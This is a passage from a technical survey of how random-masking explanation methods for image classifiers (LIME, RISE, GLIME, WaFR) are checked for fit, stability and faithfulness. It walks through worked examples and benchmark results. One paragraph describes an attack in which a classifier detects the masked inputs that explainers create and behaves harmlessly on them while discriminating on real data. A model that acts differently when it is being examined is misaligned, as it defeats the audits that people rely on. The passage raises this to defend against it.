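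The wider range follows almost directly from including nearly intact and nearly blank pictures. The other gains are harder to interpret because the correction gives most of the new masks very little weight. By the measure used earlier for LIME's kernel, 1,000 stratified masks are equivalent to about 250 equally weighted ones with 50 superpixels and only 125 with 200. A regression with 201 unknowns can then fit the heavily weighted masks too closely, which raises both the variation of the coefficients and R². The hyena maps are better evidence of a real signal, since averaging ten runs removes much of the noise. But if the correction works as intended, both samplers approach the same map with unlimited masks, so a lasting improvement could not come from a difference in what they estimate. Repeating the comparison with many more masks would show whether the two maps converge, but Rashid and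 colleagues did not vary the number of masks. They also did not test whether the classifier relied on the highlighted areas.

They mention giving every mask size equal weight, which would change the estimand, but leave this for later work. A literature search found no experiment on image classifiers that drew hierarchical masks, kept their natural weights and compared the resulting credits with those from independent masks at the same average visibility rate. *FreqRISE* (2024), which explains audio classifiers, cites TimeREISE, which mixes several mask sizes and visibility rates but works on time series. The predictions about shared rates and mixed grid sizes are therefore supported only by algebra for now.

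A direct test would need few queries. An image divided into 12 regions has only 4,096 possible masks, about half as many as RISE normally uses on ResNet-50. A researcher could record the score for every mask and then calculate the exact least-squares credits under any masking distribution on those regions, because changing the distribution changes only the weights of the scores. Any difference between the maps would then come from the estimand rather than sampling error.

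## Checking fit and stability, and reporting the result

A map fitted to noise looks much like any other once it is coloured. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists poor fit and instability among the method's main problems. It adds that a reader who notices instability can't tell which part of the procedure caused it. Running a few checks before reading the map can help narrow down the cause.

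### Held-out fit

A surrogate can learn little from scores that barely vary, so it is worth checking the spread of the recorded scores before fitting. Rashid and colleagues measure this spread with *range coverage*, the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the scores, divided by the score of the intact picture. For their photograph of an indigo bunting, a black fill spread the scores over the whole range, whereas LIME's mean-colour fill left most of them near the top.

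To measure fit, the user draws some extra masks, say 200 on top of 1,000, and keeps them out of the regression. The surrogate then predicts their scores, and the user compares its errors with those of a constant prediction, the mean score of the fitting masks:

R² = 1 − (sum of the surrogate's squared errors)/(sum of the constant's squared errors)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the constant, and a negative value means worse. If the regression used a weighting kernel, both sums need the same weights. Masks used to choose the penalty λ don't count as held out.

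R² is biased upward when it is computed on the masks used to fit the surrogate. Even if the classifier's scores are unrelated to the masks, least squares with 100 regions and 1,000 masks reaches an R² of about 0.10 on those masks, and about −0.11 on new ones. LIME's software returns a score that its documentation describes as the R² of the explanation, but it computes that score on the fitting masks, so users have to run the held-out test themselves.

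*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments* (2026), which studies networks that predict how authentic people find an image, computes a weighted fit for every image and reads each LIME map in the light of it. This is good practice because fit can vary a lot between images. It also varies with the masking distribution. For the photograph of two zebras, where either animal is enough for a score of 0.9, the best linear surrogate performs as follows with unlimited masks:

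| Visibility rate | Standard deviation of the score | Typical error of the surrogate | R² | Prediction for the intact picture (true score 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

At a rate of 0.2, the two zebras are rarely visible together, so few samples include the case the surrogate gets wrong. At 0.9, the score changes only when both are hidden, which a sum of separate effects can't express. R² is lowest at this rate even though the typical error is smallest, because the score hardly varies and a constant prediction is already accurate. A report should therefore give the typical error as well as R².

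The last column shows that a surrogate can fit its masks well and still be far off on the picture it should explain. LIME's software returns this prediction too, so the comparison takes no extra work. Sarpong and Commey define a related measure, *infidelity*, which compares the predicted and actual changes from the intact picture. At a rate of 0.5, the mean squared error for the zebras is 0.04, but the infidelity is 0.08, because the credits predict a drop of 0.4 when one zebra disappears and the score doesn't drop.

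A low R² means that much of the classifier's behaviour lies in interactions that the map leaves out. It does not make the credits wrong, because with independent masks and no penalty, each credit is still the region's average effect at that visibility rate.

### Repeating the run

The simplest stability check is to redraw the masks, refit the surrogate and compare the maps, while keeping the regions fixed. In LIME's image software, the `random_seed` setting controls the segmentation. If the user leaves it empty, the software picks a new seed for each run, so two runs may differ partly because they divided the picture differently.

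One common measure is the *Jaccard index* of two lists of top regions, which is the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two lists of 20 share 16 regions, the index is 16/24 = 0.67. The index for two random lists depends on how many regions the image has. Two random lists of 20 share about 4 regions if the image has 100, for an index of 0.11, and about 10 if it has 40, for an index of 0.33. With a sparse surrogate, the lists should contain only regions with non-zero credit, since the order of regions with zero credit is arbitrary.

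Rank correlation uses all the regions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) computes Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the credits, for every pair of runs and reports the average. This average can be low even when the important regions are stable, because dozens of regions with almost no credit change places from run to run, so the two measures are most useful together.

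*Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times with the same superpixels. It took the ten superpixels with the largest average credit and used Kendall's W to measure how well the runs agreed on their order. W is 1 for complete agreement and averages 0.1 for ten random rankings. LIME scored 0.889, LILI, a version with photorealistic infill, scored 0.852, and LIME-G, the earlier version with generated content, scored 0.723. These figures are reassuring for LIME, but they don't show whether each run would have chosen the same ten superpixels.

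### Confidence intervals from the recorded masks

Overlap describes the map as a whole. To find out how precisely the sample determines the credit of one region, the user can resample the masks, a technique called the bootstrap:

1. Take the n recorded pairs of mask and score, and draw n of them at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Refit the surrogate to this new sample.
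3. Repeat 1,000 times. For each region, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its credits is an approximate 95 per cent interval.

None of this requires new queries. If the masks came in complementary pairs, step 1 should draw whole pairs. Each resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct masks, so the method needs comfortably more masks than regions. Resampling works poorly for the lasso, which sets many credits to exactly zero. For the lasso, the share of resamples in which a region keeps a non-zero credit is easier to interpret. Alternatively, the user can choose the regions with one set of masks and estimate their credits by least squares on another set.

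With independent masks, the standard error of a credit is roughly s/√(np(1 − p)), where s is the surrogate's typical error. For s = 0.1, 1,000 masks and p = 0.5, that is 0.0063. Two regions with credits of 0.050 and 0.041 then have intervals of about 0.038 to 0.062 and 0.029 to 0.053. The interval for their difference runs from about −0.009 to 0.027, so 1,000 masks are not enough to tell which region ranks higher. The bootstrap is safer than the formula because the surrogate's errors come from interactions and can be larger on some kinds of mask than on others.

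If 100 regions all have zero credit, about five of their 95 per cent intervals will exclude zero by chance. Widening each interval from about 2 standard errors to 3.5 reduces the chance of any such false alarm to about 5 per cent.

### Other visibility rates and mask scales

These intervals describe sampling error under one masking distribution. To check how much the credits depend on that distribution, the user can refit the surrogate with at least two visibility rates and two mask scales, which requires at least four sets of masks. On a grid of patches, the fine scale can hide patches independently, and the coarse scale can hide blocks of neighbouring patches. The blocks have to shift from mask to mask because the regression can't separate the effects of patches that always appear together. With 1,000 masks per set, four sets take 4,000 queries, the number RISE uses for a single map on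 one of its networks.

Reweighting one set of masks to a different rate is no substitute for drawing new masks at that rate. With 100 regions, 1,000 masks drawn at a rate of 0.5 and reweighted to 0.6 are equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted masks.

Suppose the score is 0.3D + 0.6 × (B and C), and the classifier ignores patch A, which lies next to B and C. D is far from all three. In the coarse sets, A, B and C share a cell in half of the masks. With unlimited masks, least squares gives these credits:

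| Patch | Fine, p = 0.2 | Fine, p = 0.9 | Coarse, p = 0.2 | Coarse, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B and C, each | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

A workable rule is that a region passes if its interval lies on the same side of zero in all four sets, and to report the range of its credits alongside. Region D passes with the same value in every set. Regions B and C pass as positive evidence, but their credit varies more than fourfold. Region A fails, and someone who had used only coarse masks at p = 0.9 would have reported it as evidence against the class.

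Regions that fail should stay on the map, marked differently. A zebra's credit falls from 0.64 at a rate of 0.2 to 0.08 at 0.9, so a small sample could easily miss it at the higher rate even though the classifier responds to the zebra. A region that passes has done so only for the distributions tried, and all four sets may share a misleading fill. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with five solid colours and the mean colour, and the overlap between the top regions stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 masks. Their reruns with a single fill also disagreed, so part of that difference may be noise, but the result is still a good reason to include a second fill.

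### GLIME's experiments

Others had already reported that LIME's maps change from run to run, but Tan and colleagues also tested a cause and a remedy. They ran LIME repeatedly on 100 ImageNet photographs, using fixed superpixels and two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. For their example photograph, the top regions of two LIME runs had a Jaccard index below 0.4, although each run used 16,384 masks. The surrogate's R² was close to zero on that photograph, and also across the photographs with 2,048 masks and kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

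They trace the instability to the combination of LIME's weighting kernel and its ridge penalty. At small widths, the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero, so their order is mostly noise. Two further tests support this account. Removing the weights made LIME clearly more stable at small widths. Removing the penalty helped only slightly, because the regression then depended on the few masks with appreciable weight. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference. They attribute the poor fit to the masked pictures, which lie far from the original and differ from it only in the direction of the fill.

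GLIME-Binomial, the proposed remedy, draws masks directly from the weighted distribution. For each width, the table shows the method's average Jaccard index for the top 20 regions and the visibility rate that the width implies.

| Kernel width | Visibility rate | 128 masks | 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
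| 5 | 0.51 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The index of 0.998 in the first row is weak evidence of an informative map. At that visibility rate, a run of 1,024 masks on a picture with 40 regions would nearly always consist of 1,024 copies of the intact picture. Ten such runs would agree because they contained the same data, which would contain no information about the regions. The index should then be almost exactly 1 even with few masks. The reported index instead rises with the number of masks, so the code may not have followed the printed formula exactly, but that would not make 0.998 stronger evidence.

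Their account of the instability also depends on the Euclidean form of the kernel. With the cosine form, LIME's default for images, the penalty has little effect. The default is therefore much closer to the last row of the table, where each region is kept or hidden with nearly equal probability. An index of 0.661 means that two runs with 1,024 masks share about 16 of their top 20 regions. The differences between runs are ordinary sampling noise, which more masks will reduce.

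### Certifying the prediction

Jin and colleagues offer a "stability" guarantee, but for the classifier's prediction rather than the map. Suppose the classifier is given only the patches an explanation selects, such as the top quarter. The prediction is stable if it stays the same when a few more patches are revealed. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly classified a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but its prediction changed to "coral reef" when three more were revealed.

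Their *stability rate* at radius r is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the user reveals a random set of up to r further patches, with every such set equally likely. To estimate it, the user draws N sets, runs the classifier on each and counts the share of unchanged predictions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

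N ≥ log(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this gives 150 queries, regardless of the number of patches in the picture. Halving ε quadruples the number of queries. A second certificate applies when no sampled set changes the prediction. With log δ/log(1 − ε) queries, or 22 for the same settings, the user can say with 90 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of all such sets would change it.

Jin and colleagues applied this to 2,000 ImageNet images with 196 patches each, keeping the top 49. For the image classifiers, the patches chosen by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those chosen by gradient-based methods, and all methods beat random selection. An earlier technique, MuS, certifies that no small addition changes the prediction, but only for a smoothed classifier that averages over random masks. If that classifier keeps each patch with probability 0.25, MuS can certify at most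 two added patches. The sampling method works on the original classifier at any radius.

The radius is an upper limit on the number of patches in each draw. There are far more sets of three patches than of one or two, so 98 per cent of draws with a radius of three contain exactly three. With 147 hidden patches, a radius of 100 usually gives draws of about 74, because sets of about half the patches are the most numerous. Jin and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the 25 per cent cut-off and on how the masking works, and that a statistical guarantee does not rule out a rare set that changes the prediction.

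### Stable explanations that are wrong

A procedure that always highlights the centre of the picture has perfect overlap between runs, and so does a lasso with a penalty large enough to set every credit to zero. Checking held-out fit reveals both problems, but not every error. In the example with patches A to D, coarse masks at p = 0.9 give patch A a credit of −0.12 even though the classifier ignores it, and adding more masks only narrows the interval around that value.

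A classifier built to deceive can pass all of these checks. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP, in which a model can discriminate on real data but give unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that these methods create. An image classifier built this way would detect masked pictures and apply a simple, harmless rule to them. The surrogate would fit that rule well on held-out masks, and the credits would be the same in every run and at every visibility rate. Only tests that compare the credited pixels with the classifier's behaviour on realistic pictures could expose the deception.

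### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. They call it a proposal, not a community standard, and their two worked examples cover other methods. Applied to random masking, it asks for roughly the following:

| Item | What to state for a random-masking explanation |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | the network and its training, the picture, the class, and whether the score is a logit or a probability |
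| R2. Features and display | the segmentation algorithm with its settings and seed, the number of regions, and any clipping, smoothing or rescaling of the map |
| R3. Reference | the fill |
| R4. Perturbation distribution | the visibility rate or its distribution, the mask scale, and the weighting kernel with its distance and width |
| R5. Sampling design | the number of masks and any pairing or stratification |
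| R6. Axioms | for example, whether the credits add up to the change in score |
| R7. Approximation | the random seeds, the confidence intervals and evidence of convergence |
| R8. Sanity check | whether the map changes when the network's weights are replaced with random ones |
| R9. Evidence | at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10. Known failures | for example, unfamiliar masked pictures or redundant evidence |

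R4 is the easiest item to leave incomplete in a short description, because "LIME with default settings" can mean different kernels in different packages. The checklist has no separate item for the surrogate, so a report should also give the fitting rule, the penalty λ and how the user chose it, the held-out R² and typical error, and the range of each region's credit across the masking distributions tried.

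Publishing the masks, their scores and a map of the regions also helps, because others can then refit the surrogate with a different penalty, recompute the intervals or test for interactions without access to the classifier. A thousand masks over 100 regions take up about 12 kilobytes.

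## Testing whether the credited pixels are the ones the classifier uses

A surrogate can predict the classifier's scores on new masks well and give the same map in every run while crediting the wrong pixels, because a classifier can behave differently on masked pictures than on whole ones. *Faithfulness* is the extent to which the credited regions are the ones the classifier uses. Nobody knows which regions those are in an ordinary photograph, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Some hide the credited pixels and record the classifier's score. Others scramble the classifier to see whether the map changes, or build pictures in which they know where the evidence is.

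### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests alongside RISE. *Deletion* starts with the intact picture and blackens pixels in order of credit, highest first, until the whole picture is black. *Insertion* starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. Both tests record the class probability after every step and plot it against the share of pixels changed. The score is the area under that curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

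For example, the score for the dog photograph was 0.1 + 0.5 × head + 0.2 × body + 0 × grass − 0.1 × ball. Both tests use the same fill here.

| Test and order | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: head, body, grass, ball | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Deletion: grass, ball, body, head | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Insertion: head, body, grass, ball | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
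| Insertion: grass, ball, body, head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.18 |

The area is the sum of the five scores, with the first and last at half weight, divided by the number of steps, which is four. For the first row, that is (0.35 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.05)/4 = 0.15. A random order averages 0.40 on both tests, so the correct order does much better than chance.

Both tests use only the order of the credits, so neither can check whether a credit has the right size or sign. RISE gave the grass 0.40 and least squares gave it zero, but the two methods get identical scores because they rank the four quarters identically.

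Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that don't depend on human judgement. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a map that credits the road is correct, but it would score badly against a box that a person drew around the car. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

The insertion and deletion tests use different starting pictures. Insertion starts from a blurred canvas because, on a plain one, an oval patch of restored pixels may look like a balloon to the classifier. Blurring makes such accidents less likely. It doesn't work well for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

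Redundant evidence is a problem for both tests. In the example of the dog with a collar and two ears, the score was 0.4 × collar + 0.6 × (either ear). The three possible kinds of order score as follows.

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| collar, ear, ear | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| ear, ear, collar | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| ear, collar, ear | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| average of all orders | 0.63 | 0.63 |

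The last of the three orders scores worst on deletion and best on insertion. No fair map can produce it, because the ears are interchangeable and should get equal credit. A lasso that arbitrarily kept one ear and dropped the other could produce it, and would then score better than the fair map on insertion.

The second order is the correct ranking at a visibility rate of 0.2, where each ear gets 0.48 and the collar 0.40. It does no better than a random order on the deletion test and worse than a random order on the insertion test. These tests hide regions in a particular sequence, which is itself a choice of masks, so a map that is correct for other masks can fail them.

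### When the test hides pixels as the explainer did

RISE and the deletion test both black out pixels. If blacking out a region lowers the score only because it creates a strange edge, RISE still gives the region credit and the deletion test confirms it. The test therefore measures only how well the map predicts the effect of blacking out pixels, not whether the classifier uses them.

Suppose a linear classifier has a total weight of 1 on region 1, which has a brightness of 0.8, and a total weight of 0.5 on region 2, which has a brightness of 0.9.

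| Fill | Credit of region 1 | Credit of region 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.80 | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.45 | region 1 |
| White | 1 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.20 | 0.5 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.05 | region 2 |

Each map gets the best possible deletion score when the test uses that map's own fill and the worst possible score when it uses the other map's fill.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured this effect on ResNet-50. They computed Shapley values for 25 regions with each of four fills, then tested every map with all four fills under two scoring rules. The map whose fill matched the test ranked first in six of the eight comparisons and a very close second in the other two. The map made with the dataset's mean colour scored 0.044 better than the one made with simple inpainting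 when the test used the mean colour, but 0.070 worse when the test used inpainting.

They defend the tests by arguing that the mismatch lowers a method's score less than choosing a weaker method would. In the inpainting test, Shapley values made with the mean colour still scored 0.40, while the best method of any other kind, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), scored 0.35. LRP passes the classifier's score backwards through the network's layers. The circularity therefore seems too small to explain the lead of Shapley values over other methods in this experiment, but it is large enough to determine which of two versions of the same method scores higher.

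Phang, Park and Geras (2020) found something similar in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, where they trained networks to produce masks. When they used one training objective at a time, the objective of preserving the classifier's prediction produced the masks that scored best on a metric that also rewards preserving it.

### Forty ways of hiding pixels

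If the fill affects the test, two researchers can rank the same methods differently. To see how often this happens, Blücher and colleagues ran the test in 40 ways on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four region counts from 25 to 5,000, and two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. The fills were the mean colour, content from another photograph, a single colour taken from the same photograph, simple inpainting, and inpainting by a diffusion model (an image generator). In each set-up they ranked five gradient-based or propagation methods and a random order.

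Hiding the most-credited pixels first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and hiding the least-credited first produced 23. A researcher could, in principle, search for a set-up in which a favourite method wins. When the fill badly damaged the classifier's predictions, a random pixel order even beat established methods.

The fill affects the two hiding orders in opposite ways. Let R be the average class probability when the tester hides regions in random order. Hiding the most-credited pixels first should lower the average below R, and since a probability can't be negative, the largest possible improvement over random order is R. Hiding the least-credited pixels first should keep the average above R, with a largest possible improvement of 1 − R. A harsh fill makes R small, which leaves little room to tell good maps apart when the most-credited pixels are hidden first. A mild fill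 makes R large, which leaves little room when the least-credited pixels are hidden first.

Blücher and colleagues propose adding the two improvements:

(R − average when hiding the most-credited first) + (average when hiding the least-credited first − R)

R cancels out, and the largest possible total is always 1. The result is called the *symmetric relevance gain*. Hiding the least-credited pixels first produces the same pictures as insertion with that fill, in reverse order, so the measure equals insertion minus deletion. For the dog, the correct order scores 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, and a random order scores zero on average. Pihlgren and Främling's comparison of masks used the same difference.

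This measure reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining disagreements were about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The standard deviation of LRP's score across the set-ups fell from about 0.11 to 0.02. A tester can therefore use a fill that needs little compute instead of a diffusion model and expect nearly the same ranking.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong, though. None of the methods in the 40-way comparison used random masks, and the fix removes the effect of a fill's average damage but not the preference for some masks over others. For the dog with the collar and two ears, the order "ear, ear, collar" is right at a visibility rate of 0.2, but it gets 0.57 − 0.63 = −0.07, worse than a random order.

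The results for single-region masks also conflict. Blücher and colleagues report 0.33 for a method that hides one region at a time and 0.25 for one that shows only one region. Pihlgren and Främling found a small advantage for showing one region. The two studies used different fills, numbers of regions and ways of calculating credit, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any one cause.

### Scrambling or retraining the classifier

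In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't hide any part of the image. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so an explanation of the network should change when the weights do. In the *parameter randomisation test*, the tester replaces the weights with random numbers (all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer) and compares the new map with the original. In a second version, the tester retrains the network on pictures with shuffled labels.

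Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two methods that work backwards from the network's output, fail because they are insensitive to the weights, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Such maps can look convincing because they follow the edges in the picture. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in the original experiments passed fully. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave very similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. The paper also notes that numerical similarity measures sometimes registered a difference between maps that looked alike, so the result can depend on how the tester compares them.

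Methods based on random masks should pass easily, because they use only the classifier's scores. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which introduced h-Shap, every method compared on a synthetic dataset passed when the researchers randomised all the weights. The masks that Phang and colleagues trained also passed.

LIME and RISE maps can vary with the random masks, so anyone applying the test to them should use the same masks for both networks, or check that scrambling changes the map more than a rerun does. A scrambled network may also give nearly the same score to every masked picture. All the credits are then close to zero, but software that rescales each map to the full range of colours will display the remaining noise as if it were a strong pattern.

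Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that reversed the sign of every credit would pass, because its maps would still depend on the weights. Failing can also be ambiguous. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, both guided and ordinary backpropagation passed. If a picture has one central object, a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to it, so similar maps could be accurate for both.

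Another test, *remove and retrain*, deals with the unfamiliarity of masked pictures by training a new network on them. Phang and colleagues borrow it from Hooker and colleagues. The tester removes the most-credited pixels from all the training pictures and trains the new network on what remains. If it is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels carried information about the class. Phang and colleagues found such a drop for their masks. But the new network may do well by using pixels that the original didn't use, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the original map was wrong.

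### Planting the evidence

The tester can also construct pictures in which the location of the evidence is known. Danese and colleagues did this in two ways to test WaFR. One used synthetic scenes in which a checkerboard square lay among squares with other patterns on a textured background, and they trained small networks to decide whether the checkerboard was present. The *pointing game* counts how often the pixel with the most credit lies inside the target.

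WaFR found the target in at least 99.5 per cent of scenes at every size up to 8,192 pixels per side. With about the same number of queries, RISE did almost as well at 512 pixels but found the target in only 25 per cent of scenes at 8,192, because its mask cells grow with the image. RISE's masks are clearly at fault, since an accurate network has to use the checkerboard. However, these scenes suit WaFR's search because they have one small target and no redundant evidence.

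The second test, *GridPG*, joins four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid. It explains one class at a time and measures the share of positive credit that falls in that class's photograph. A random map scores 0.25. The last column of the following table gives this share, and the other columns show results for ResNet-50 on single photographs. *μFidelity* hides random sets of patches and measures how closely ranking the sets by total credit matches ranking them by change in score. A perfect match scores 1.

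| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | μFidelity | Share in the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 | 0.250 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.184 | 0.250 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.310 | 0.655 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 | 0.280 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.391 | 0.627 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 | 0.846 |
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.537 | 0.905 |

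A random map scores better than occlusion on deletion, probably because removing scattered pixels damages the picture more quickly than removing one connected area. On insertion, a centered blob that ignores both the picture and the classifier scores closer to RISE than to the random map, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Any test on ordinary photographs should therefore include both the random map and the blob as controls.

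Known-answer tests have their own weakness. The tester knows where the evidence is but has to assume that the classifier uses it. A network might recognise the checkerboard from one corner. It might also use a region that contains no evidence, such as a watermark whose pattern it subtracts from the object underneath. A correct map would then credit the watermark.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reduces this problem by training two networks on the same pictures, which each contain a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and the other the shape, so a faithful map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. A method that only follows edges or always credits the centre fails this test.

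### How RISE can score 0.923 and 0.021 on the same pictures

RISE has the best insertion score in the table and almost the worst share in the right photograph. Danese and colleagues found a starker contrast on VisA, a set of photographs of industrial products in which people have outlined the defects. They tested 100 defective products at several resolutions.

| Method | AUROC | Share of credit in the defect's box |
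|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.500 | 0.019 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.688 | 0.034 |
| Occlusion | 0.769 | 0.237 |
| LIME | 0.656 | 0.056 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.691 | 0.116 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.021 |
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.648 |

By the first measure, RISE is as good as WaFR. By the second, it is barely distinguishable from a random map.

*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the defect has more credit than a randomly chosen pixel near the defect. It depends only on the order of the credits. The second measure is the share of the picture's total positive credit that lies inside the box around the defect, so it depends on the amounts.

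RISE gives even a pixel with no influence the overall average score, which is usually well above zero. Suppose 200 of a picture's 10,000 pixels form the defect, and RISE gives each of those 0.55 and every other pixel 0.50.

- Every defect pixel outranks every other pixel, so the AUROC is 1.
- The defect's share of the credit is (200 × 0.55)/(200 × 0.55 + 9,800 × 0.50) = 110/5,010, or 2.2 per cent. A uniform map would give it 2.0 per cent.

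Subtracting 0.50 from every pixel's RISE value would raise the share to 100 per cent without changing the pixels' ranking. The low share therefore reflects the constant background in RISE's values far more than a failure to find the defects. The measure favours WaFR because, when its search finds any small squares, WaFR gives positive credit only inside them.

Danese and colleagues checked how much this matters. When they kept only the 0.1 per cent of pixels with the most credit, RISE's share rose from 0.021 to 0.585, compared with 0.658 for WaFR. They also tried WaFR with its original regression values outside the selected squares, and its share fell slightly, to 0.620. WaFR seems to concentrate credit better, but most of the 0.63 gap in the main comparison comes from RISE's background.

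AUROC can also overstate a map's quality. Danese and colleagues compare the defect only with a window around it, so that distant background doesn't dominate the result in very large pictures. For a defect of 400 pixels, the window extends 80 pixels beyond the box on each side, so a map isn't penalized for strongly crediting something in a far corner. They also point out that the outlined defect may not include all the evidence the classifier uses, so both measures test agreement with a person's outline more directly than they test faithfulness.

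### Class information in the shape of a mask

Another common argument for a map is that the classifier gives the same answer when it is given only the most-credited pixels, with the rest greyed out. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) shows that this isn't enough, because the positions of the grey pixels can themselves carry information about a class.

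Researchers searched for masks that would make a classifier predict the wrong class for small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. For a photograph of a ship, the classifier gave "cat" a probability of at most 0.00001, but a mask optimised for "cat" produced an area under the insertion curve of 0.18 for that class. For a photograph of a bird, a mask optimised for "frog" produced an area of 0.71. Every visible pixel came from the original photograph, and the rest were plain grey.

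Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic. An explanation method is *complete* if it can support the classes that the classifier rates as likely, and *sound* if it can't support the others. To measure both, they compare the insertion area for each class with the probability that the classifier gives that class on the intact picture. In one ImageNet photograph, "desk" had a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" had 0.13. Their method with weak smoothing reached areas of 0.70 and 0.29, so the area for "desktop computer" was more than twice its probability. With stronger smoothing, the areas were 0.65 and 0.15. The weakly smoothed version would still have scored higher on ordinary insertion, which measures only the top class.

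Random masks are less exposed to this problem because their shapes don't depend on the class. The risk returns when a finished map is tested by keeping only its top pixels, because the credits then determine the shape. One check is to make a second map for an unlikely class and run insertion on both. If the picture shows a bird and the top pixels for "frog" produce a high probability of "frog", the same result for "bird" means little. LIME and RISE can produce the second map from the same masks and queries if the user saved the scores for all classes.

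Gupta and colleagues say that trained networks generally keep working on masked pictures in practice. This claim is too general, since Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 became unreliable with only a quarter of the patches black. Gupta and colleagues also found that smoothing and coarse masks greatly improved soundness and reduced completeness only slightly. This finding is more useful here, because it gives a reason for RISE's large cells besides how the map looks.

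### Confidence in meaningless pixels

A map that credits scattered background pixels may be right even if it looks wrong. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from CIFAR-10 pictures step by step, keeping those that mattered most to the classifier's confidence. They found small sets of pixels that the classifier still assigned to the same class with at least 99 per cent confidence, although people could see nothing meaningful in them.

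To test whether these pixels contain real information, Carter and colleagues kept 5 per cent of each CIFAR-10 picture, or 10 per cent of each ImageNet picture, and trained new classifiers on these fragments alone. The new classifiers also did well on fragments of test pictures. They call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier relies on patterns that hold across the dataset but mean nothing to a person.

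A reader therefore can't reject a map just because it doesn't highlight the object. A map that does highlight the object doesn't rule out overinterpretation either, because several separate sets of pixels may each be enough for the classifier to make its prediction.

The finding by Gupta and colleagues complicates the retraining experiment. The original classifier determined which pixels to keep, so their positions may reveal its prediction even if their colours do not. Carter and colleagues selected pixels using the predicted class rather than the true one, which prevents the selection from revealing the correct answer for misclassified pictures, but the positions could still reveal the prediction.

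### Similar classifiers with different maps

People sometimes use a map to learn about the world, such as what makes a picture look real. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) tests whether maps can support such conclusions. The researchers used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people had found 1,367 AI-generated pictures. Several networks predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80 per cent of the accuracy that the noise in the ratings allows.

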